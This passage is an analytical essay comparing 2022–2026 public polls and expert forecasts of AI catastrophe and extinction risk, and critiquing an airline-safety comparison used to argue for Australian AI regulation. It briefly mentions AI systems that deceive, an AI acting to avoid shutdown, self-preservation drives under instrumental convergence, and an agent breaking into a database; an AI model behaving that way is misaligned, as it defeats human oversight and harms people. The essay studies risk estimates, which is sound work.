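Questions about worry are even harder to turn into probabilities, because worry depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned because his children are at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% may not be concerned because he can't do anything about it. Telling a pollster that you are "not at all concerned" about the end of the human race also sounds a bit callous, which probably raises the share of people who say they are concerned. Quinnipiac's wording was also milder than YouGov's. It is easier to be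 concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of humanity, and this may explain much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the figures of around 40% that YouGov had been getting.

In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Rankings like this don't measure how likely people think extinction is, because someone who thinks it is practically impossible can still pick the most likely causes.

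Of these question forms, only asking for a number gives an answer that can be compared directly with a tolerated probability. It is also the form most likely to collect numbers that people made up on the spot. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents who give a percentage may not understand what it implies, and expected the answers to depend heavily on the wording and the options offered.

### What the warnings may have done to the answers

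The difference between The Argument's 27% in early June and Politico's 63% in mid-September doesn't show that the warnings more than doubled the number of frightened Americans, as the example of the ten imaginary people illustrates. The 37% who told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain might be a fairer match for "likely". Even that comparison mixes registered voters with all adults, and the polls used different wording.

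The Harvard survey gives some idea of how far arguments can move people. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same question before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range because a few people crossed the boundary between them. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

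Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after an hour with a speaker who had come to persuade them, though the poll was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study.

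The general public probably resembles the newcomers more than the experts, so the September warnings could well have raised people's estimates. But reading a headline on a phone has much less effect than spending an hour in a lecture hall. A rise of several percentage points seems plausible, but one of 30 or 40 would be surprising. The effect also depended on whether people believed those giving the warnings. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful.

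YouGov found that the share of liberals who were concerned rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives fell by one point. This suggests that alarming news does not alarm everybody. President Trump had spent that September playing down the danger, and many conservatives may have taken their cue from him. The comparison also covers three years of other events, including his return to office, so the figures don't show how much of the rise among liberals was due to the events of a few weeks in September.

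It is also unclear whether the effect will last. YouGov's April 2023 poll also came shortly after a public alarm, an open letter in which technology leaders and researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Concern about extinction was ten points lower at the end of 2024, even though AI had become far more capable in the intervening 20 months. If concern depends more on the news than on the technology, it may be lower in a 2027 poll taken when AI is less in the news.

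### Safety against speed

The autumn polls also asked what should be done. These questions come closer to measuring how much risk people would accept than questions about belief do, because people have to weigh a danger against something else. However, none of them stated a probability.

When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

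CBS News summarised its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results fit this: slowing down was the most popular answer, 17 points ahead of stopping. Public First didn't offer slowing down as an option. It found that 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People who preferred slowing down had to choose a pause, continued development or "don't know", which may be why support for a pause was 18 points higher than support for stopping in Quinnipiac's poll. Public First also reminded people of the benefits, and its poll was the only one in which at least 30% favoured continuing.

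A poll for the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development. Between 24 and 28 September, interviewers reached 2,140 adults through a panel that NORC recruits by random selection rather than from online volunteers. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly, but 54% of Republicans also said so.

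Competition with China, the usual argument against slowing down, didn't seem to persuade many people. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten chose careful development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said this about competing with China. Neither poll asked people to imagine that China had built the more powerful system first, though. "Staying ahead" sounds like a matter of prestige, which people might give up more readily than military security.

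### What a wish to slow down can imply

Suppose a nurse believes AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would accept 5%, while an accountant believes the chance is 0.1% and would accept 0.01%. Both tell Quinnipiac that companies should slow down, although the nurse would accept 500 times as much risk as the accountant. Their answer shows at most that each of them sees more risk than they would accept, so nobody can work out how much they would accept without knowing how much they see.

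Wanting companies to slow down may not show that people find the present risk intolerable. Someone who would tolerate a 20% chance of extinction and believes the chance is 10% might still want companies to slow down if that would lower it to 5%, just as people who are happy to drive still buy cars with airbags. The demand to stop, which 30% made, is better evidence of intolerance, but they asked for a halt only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. They weren't asked what result would satisfy them.

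Many of these people were also thinking about things other than extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% wanted the standards without that concern. Over half expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was about as popular a priority as keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver from Minnesota whose main fear is a stream of driverless trucks on his interstate. He could believe that the chance of extinction is zero and still want AI to slow down. Another motive is distrust, as 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who wants an independent body to set the standards may care more about who decides than about how strict the standards are.

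People who saw a danger but did not ask for a halt are more informative about tolerance. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Among Trump voters the figures were 60% and 44%, which leaves at least 16%. Some of these people will have been unsure what to do, and others must have decided that the benefits were worth the risk or that a pause wouldn't work. Likewise, at least 8% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about human survival but did not ask companies to stop. If a Politico respondent who saw a moderate risk took that to mean 10%, and really did want development to continue, she would tolerate a far higher risk than the half of Australians who refused a 1% chance of catastrophe in SARA 2025.

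Comparing that Australian result with the median belief of 15% among Americans in 2023 doesn't show that most people thought they were living with 15 times the risk they would accept. Even if the two surveys had covered the same country, year and harm, the half of the public who put the chance at 15% or more might not be the half who refused 1%. The share of people who did both could be anything from zero to 50%. It's probably well above zero, since people who dislike AI are likely to see more danger in it and to want less of it, but a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to measure it.

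## What experts estimate

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance of a global catastrophe under different scenarios. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are above the 1% chance that half of the Australians in SARA 2025 refused to accept, but neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

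### Estimates from 2026

The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people, by the end of it. A 10% chance of 800 million deaths comes to 80 million expected deaths, the same as a 1% chance of extinction. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08% for 2030 and 1% for 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in 2030, and their estimates were 1% for 2030 and 5% for 2050.

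Each figure assumes that its scenario happens, so none is an overall forecast. Someone who gave both answers for 2100, thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between would put the overall chance at 6%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could ever kill that many people, since smaller disasters might frighten governments into acting first.

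The institute also questioned superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters have usually given lower estimates of extinction than experts, so they probably expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that it would cause extinction.

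Another panel gave much higher figures for a much shorter period. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, where Noetel works, asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk. Under the Delphi method, the specialists could revise their answers after seeing how the rest of the panel responded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* lists the top figures as 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, and 21% for people using AI to build weapons, attack computer systems or cause mass harm.

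These percentages cover much smaller events than the loss of a tenth of humanity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of what counted: more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or vast intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A specialist who expected one ruinous cyberattack and no deaths could have given the same 21% as one who expected a pandemic. The figures are for a future in which nobody takes further precautions specific to AI. With cost-effective precautions, the panel still put the probability of each of the 24 risks above 5%.

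The separate figures are hard to combine into a total. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The real total should be lower because the risks overlap. For example, a race between companies could produce a system that somebody then uses as a weapon. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that AI would kill even 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. People may also give each risk more weight when they rate risks one at a time than when they estimate a single total.

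People who work on the problem gave a much higher estimate of the long-term risk. In February, the organisers of a summit on threats to humanity's survival surveyed attendees, and 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question covered any cause, not just AI, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to build a career around it, so a high median was almost guaranteed. The 59 may still be right, but their median can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

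*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects even higher estimates from individuals. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

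### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Far fewer forecasters have given a figure for extinction alone. The best known come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives separate medians for catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe has the same 10% threshold as in 2026, and the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

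Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. The AI experts, a group of about 30, put them at 12% and 3%. For extinction by 2030, the median estimate was 0.0001% (1 in a million) among superforecasters and 0.02% (1 in 5,000) among experts.

Both groups thought extinction several times less likely than catastrophe. Some participants pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources killing them. Others argued that an AI might have reason to act before people could shut it down, and would need to succeed only once. Experts rated extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe. If the experts of 2026 applied the same ratio, their estimates of 2% and 10% for catastrophe would imply roughly 0.5% and 2.5% for extinction.

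The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 0.088%. Their estimate may be weak evidence about the future. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts, so those who did best may simply know how the others think.

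Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 and reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

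The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the people with the best short-range records were no more or less worried about the long term than everyone else. The results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction, but they do weaken one reason for a low estimate, the belief that very powerful AI is a long way off.

A questionnaire after the tournament gives some idea of how much that belief mattered. Participants had to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among superforecasters who answered, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among experts it rose from 2% to 6%. However, the new question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters had already put extinction from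 all causes at 1% during the tournament, so the wording may explain part of the increase.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Headlines about AI researchers seeing a 5% chance of extinction usually rely on a survey from autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, and randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares later adapted one of these questions for their Harvard audience.

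The 1,321 people asked about "future AI advances" as the cause, with no deadline, gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the question added "within the next 100 years", the median was still 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median estimate twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from all of them. The narrower question probably drew higher estimates because it brought a particular story to mind. A gap of 5 percentage points between two surveys could therefore come from wording alone.

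Dietterich, the former association president who declined to take part, told Scientific American that some questions asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for one question, which asked how good or bad such machines would be. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% to outcomes as bad as extinction. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't include the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

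Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it never specified how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist, and he called the result "baseless speculation" that draws attention away from present harms. This criticism is harder to answer, because one researcher who gives 5% may be imagining an engineered virus and another a slow loss of political power to machines, so averaging their answers doesn't estimate the chance of either.

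Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, she describes the answers as rough estimates and argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The answers support that modest conclusion much better than they support any exact percentage.

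Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, since only 15% of those invited took part. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Still, the survey shows only that about 1,400 of roughly 20,000 invited researchers would answer 5% or more, and the views of those who didn't reply have to be inferred.

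Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment, and she sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low. The headline "researchers see a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" therefore overstates what the researchers said. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote her defence in October 2025.

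In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported how 241 AI models answered the question put to researchers in the 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers ranged from zero to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because they trained on much of the same text, which probably included reports of the survey.

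### The 3% who named existential risk

A University College London survey of 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 seems to contradict these estimates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted by subject the 3,718 replies to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4%, or about 126, were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not".

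That reading goes too far, because a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other risks are. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% but name fake videos as their greatest worry, because the videos are already misleading voters. If all 4,260 researchers thought like this, the survey would have recorded no concern about existential risk. Another researcher might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

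The 2023 survey had found both patterns in the same population. Of those asked about 11 possible dangers, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger. Yet the survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% for existential risk gives 12%, or less if some replies fell into more than one category.

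Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the 2023 survey wrongly treated researchers as having special access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hid their uncertainty. Grace points out that the London survey had a response rate of about 4%. The London report gives 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

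Another result from the London survey is better evidence of tolerance, as 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks. If the researchers in the two surveys held the same views, at least 37% would both put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more and think the benefits at least as large as the risks. That would make them far more tolerant than the Australians in SARA. However, the London researchers may have been thinking of everyday risks when they compared risks with benefits.

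### Why the estimates differ

Estimates vary with the deadline, the outcome, who is asked and how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% by 2100 and 0.02% by 2030, a 150-fold difference. Their estimate for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and they considered catastrophe about four times as likely as extinction. In 2026, experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as high assuming rapid progress as it was assuming slow progress.

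Because of these differences, two people who disagree about very little can give hugely different estimates. An expert could, without contradicting herself, tell one interviewer that the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 is 1 in 5,000 and tell another that the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 12%. Some categories of harm don't require anyone to die. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, includes both extinction and very low self-reported well-being in a broad group of bad outcomes.

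Differences in wording do not explain all of the disagreement among experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group regards AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent that develops a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

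The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Learning about such arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read them. The survey included only about ten safety researchers and had a 10% response rate, so it's better evidence of what experts disagree about than of how many are on each side.

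### Practitioners who gave both numbers

Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), working with the Future of Life Institute, asked 111 people with experience in US national security how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed 10 million people or more. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes that level as the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

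If the people who answered both questions were typical of the whole sample, at least 21% put the risk below 5% and still found it at or above their limit. The 61% whose estimate was at or above their limit include anyone who gave the same number twice, even if that number was zero, so fewer than 61% may think the risk is too high. The other 39% saw less risk than they would accept. The respondents are used to weighing danger against an advantage over rival countries, and the public might well answer differently.

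### How the estimates compare with a 1% limit

The table gives medians unless it states otherwise.

| Group | Harm | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 1% | 5% | 10% |
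| 272 specialists (MIT, 2026) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or vast intangible harm | Mean above 10% for each of 18 risks | – | – |
| 59 AI safety leaders (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | – | – | 25% |
| 111 security practitioners (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) | At least 10 million deaths | – | 40% of them said 5% or more | – |
| Superforecasters (Hadshar, 2022) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
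| Superforecasters (Hadshar, 2022) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (Hadshar, 2022) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts (Hadshar, 2022) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | – | – | 5% within 100 years; 5% or 10% with no date |

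Every estimate in the last column is above 1% except the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. For 2030, only the specialists' figures are above 1%, and those figures cover events far smaller than extinction.

Superforecasters, a credible group, put the risk at 0.38%, so not every serious estimate exceeds what the public would accept. But half of the Australians refused a 1% risk, and nobody knows how many of them would have refused 0.38%. The Australians were considering AI with enormous benefits, so the fairest comparison is with estimates that assume AI becomes very powerful. On that assumption, superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the 2026 experts put catastrophe at 10%. Comparisons with airline safety, which produce the widely quoted gaps of 4,000 and 30,000 times, imply a limit far below any estimate in the last column.

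## Comparing AI with airline safety

In SARA 2025, 94% of the Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Noetel compares this with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times if AI experts are right. Taken literally, an airline standard would allow about a 1 in 700,000 chance of extinction over 75 years. That is thousands of times lower than the 1% risk of catastrophe that about half of the same people did not refuse.

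The 94% combines people who wanted AI to be as safe as aviation with people who wanted it to be safer. Noetel's article doesn't quote the question or list the other answers, so the remaining 6%, about 56 people, may have wanted a lower standard or been unsure. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone can't account for such a large majority.

The missing wording matters because "expect" can mean either "require" or "predict". Anyone who meant it as a prediction was expressing confidence that AI will be as safe as flying, not demanding that it be. Probably few people meant it that way, since only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

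### Where 4,000 and 30,000 come from

Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. These figures are consistent, since more than 4.5 billion passengers flew in 2024, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, and 4.5 billion divided by 30 million is 150.

Noetel's article and the University of Queensland's summary don't show how his team turned expert forecasts into a ratio, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. It starts from the 2022 forecasting tournament's estimates of a 2.13% and a 12% chance of catastrophe, which match Noetel's range of 2% to 12%. It assumes a world population of 8 billion, a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of them, and a period of 75 years.

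| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Expected deaths from a catastrophe | 17.0 million | 96 million |
| Total expected deaths | 47.4 million | 336 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 633,000 | 4.48 million |
| Multiple of 150 airline deaths | about 4,200 | about 29,900 |

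Only the sum of the extinction and catastrophe risks comes close to both published figures. Extinction alone gives multiples of about 2,700 and 21,000, and catastrophe alone gives about 1,500 and 8,500. Noetel also asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about 330 per crash, which is roughly a full plane. He therefore seems to have multiplied yearly deaths rather than the risk of a single flight.

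The reconstruction mistakenly counts extinction twice. An event that kills everyone also kills more than a tenth of humanity, so the 2.13% already includes the 0.38%. Removing the overlap leaves a 1.75% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, and the superforecasters' total falls to 44.4 million expected deaths. The multiples become about 3,900 and 27,700. These also round to 4,000 and 30,000, so we can't tell from the published figures whether Noetel's team made the same mistake, but the effect would be small if they did.

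A bigger uncertainty is how many people a catastrophe would kill. An event counts as a catastrophe if it kills at least a tenth of humanity. If the typical catastrophe short of extinction killed half of humanity rather than a tenth, the superforecasters' multiple would rise from 3,900 to about 8,900.

Noetel describes the forecasters behind the 2% to 12% range as people with proven records in prediction tournaments. The superforecasters have such records, but the 12%, and therefore the figure of 30,000, comes from about 30 AI experts whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject.

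### How the gap changes with other figures

An average of 150 deaths a year is low for aviation. Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, gives 420 deaths for 2025 and an average of 276 a year over the most recent decade. With 276 deaths as the standard, the multiples fall by almost half, to about 2,100 and 15,000. More than half of those who died in 2025 were killed by one crash, that of an Air India Dreamliner at Ahmedabad, so a single year is a poor guide. (The International Federation of Airworthiness gives odds of 1 in 15 million, which would mean about 300 deaths a year. It calls these lifetime odds, but they make sense only for a single flight.)

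The ratio also depends on how often a person flies. With about 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year and 8 billion people, the average person takes a flight roughly once every two years, though many Australians fly much more. Someone who takes four flights a year has a 1 in 7.5 million chance of dying on one of them. The superforecasters' estimates put each person's yearly chance of dying from AI at about 1 in 13,500, which makes AI about 560 times as dangerous as flying for that person. For someone who takes 100 flights a year, AI is about 22 times as dangerous.

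Noetel's figure is an average for the whole period to 2100, although he calls it "the level of risk Australians currently face". The forecasters expected most of the danger to come later in that period. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1 in a million and the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Over those eight years, that comes to about 11,000 expected deaths a year, or about 70 times the airline figure. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 come to about 3,500 times the airline figure.

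Those forecasts are now four years old, and the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If we count only the minimum 800 million deaths and spread them over five years, the multiples are about 850 and 10,700. Noetel's figure of 4,000 lies between them, so he may be about right on the present danger, although his own sources don't provide the evidence for it.

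### What airline safety would mean for extinction

The calculation can also run in the other direction, from a standard of safety to a chance of extinction. If extinction may cause no more expected deaths than flying does, the yearly limit is:

150 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 1 in 53 million.

Over 75 years, the limit adds up to about 1 in 710,000, or 0.00014%. Even the superforecasters' median near-term estimate is too high, because 1 in a million by 2030 is 1 in 8 million a year, almost seven times the annual limit.

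The risk of extinction from non-human causes is also above this limit. The same superforecasters put it at 0.0043% by 2100, about 30 times the limit. A respondent who held AI to this standard would want it to be far less likely to end humanity than the background hazards people already live with. That is defensible, because building AI is a choice and those hazards are not. But if AI could remove even a thirtieth of the natural risk, it could pose a risk as high as the limit without raising the total chance of extinction.

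A total risk of 1% is about 7,100 times the airline limit. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk accepted it, at least 44% of SARA's respondents both accepted that risk and expected AI to be as safe as flying. If 15% were unsure, the overlap is at least 29%. If both answers are about extinction, they can't both describe the highest risk these respondents would accept.

A respondent could sincerely accept the 1% risk and also insist on airline safety if she pictured a disaster smaller than extinction, because the 1% question was about a "catastrophic" risk. A 1% chance of losing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, or 133 a year over 75 years, which is slightly below Noetel's figure for flying. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, expected deaths per year would be about 700 times the airline figure.

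The terms of the two questions also differed. The 1% question offered a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life in return for the risk, whereas Noetel mentions no benefit attached to the airline standard and no drawback to meeting it. People may say they want something to be as safe as a plane and still accept more risk when they get something in return. The 1% question is therefore the better guide to what risk people would accept in exchange for benefits, although the airline question may be the better guide to what they think companies owe them.

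### What people may have had in mind

Flying is a sensible comparison because most people have an idea of how safe it is, even if few could put a number on it. The result also makes it hard to argue that Australians would be content with AI as long as it was no more dangerous than driving. But the question referred to "AI systems", and respondents may well have thought of everyday tools, such as chatbots that suggest recipes and phones that recognise faces.

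Other answers give some support to this everyday reading. In SARA, 57% named privacy when asked what stops people from using AI. The Safe AI Campaign found in February 2026 that Australians' main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. But respondents to the 2024 edition of SARA chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as the government's top priority for AI, so people also had larger disasters in mind. Some of the 94% were probably thinking about products and others about catastrophes, and the airline figure can be converted into a chance of extinction only for the second group.

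People who want AI to meet the "safety standards" of commercial aviation may be thinking of licensed pilots, regular inspections and published accident investigations rather than a death rate. They could be satisfied with a similar system of checks for AI even if the remaining chance of extinction were far above 1 in 700,000.

That system of checks also depends on learning from accidents. The International Federation of Airworthiness attributes aviation's improvement to lessons from serious mishaps, starting with crashes in the 1930s that exposed the limits of wooden aircraft. Learmount notes that airlines now carry about four times as many passengers as in 1980, with a far better safety record. AI developers can learn in the same way from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or an agent that breaks into a database, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction.

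An airline standard for AI would also be impossible to check, because there are no repeated trials. Passengers make billions of airline journeys a year, which is enough to measure how often people die on planes. Humanity would almost certainly survive the next decade whether the yearly chance of extinction from AI was 1 in 53 million or 1 in 53,000, so its survival would not show which figure was right. A regulator would have to rely on arguments and forecasts, and informed forecasters already disagree by much more than the precision the standard requires.

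Expected deaths also distort the comparison because they treat extinction as a long series of separate accidents. On the superforecasters' estimates, AI causes about 590,000 expected deaths a year, while road crashes kill about 1.2 million people. By this measure, AI is thousands of times worse than flying but only half as bad as driving, and someone could use the same arithmetic to argue that people already accept risks of this size. But anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths should set a limit stricter than 1 in 700,000. The airline comparison therefore overstates the public's demands if people had everyday AI in mind, and may understate them if they had extinction in mind.

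### The argument over Australian regulation

Noetel uses the gap to argue that Australia needs laws written for AI, because systems that can pursue goals on their own create risks that consumer law doesn't cover. He points out that aviation, nuclear power and medicines each have their own regulation, and that the public expects no less for AI. He proposes mandatory safety tests for the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Nine in ten of SARA's respondents said that such safeguards would increase their trust, and 83% thought that regulation already lagged behind the technology.

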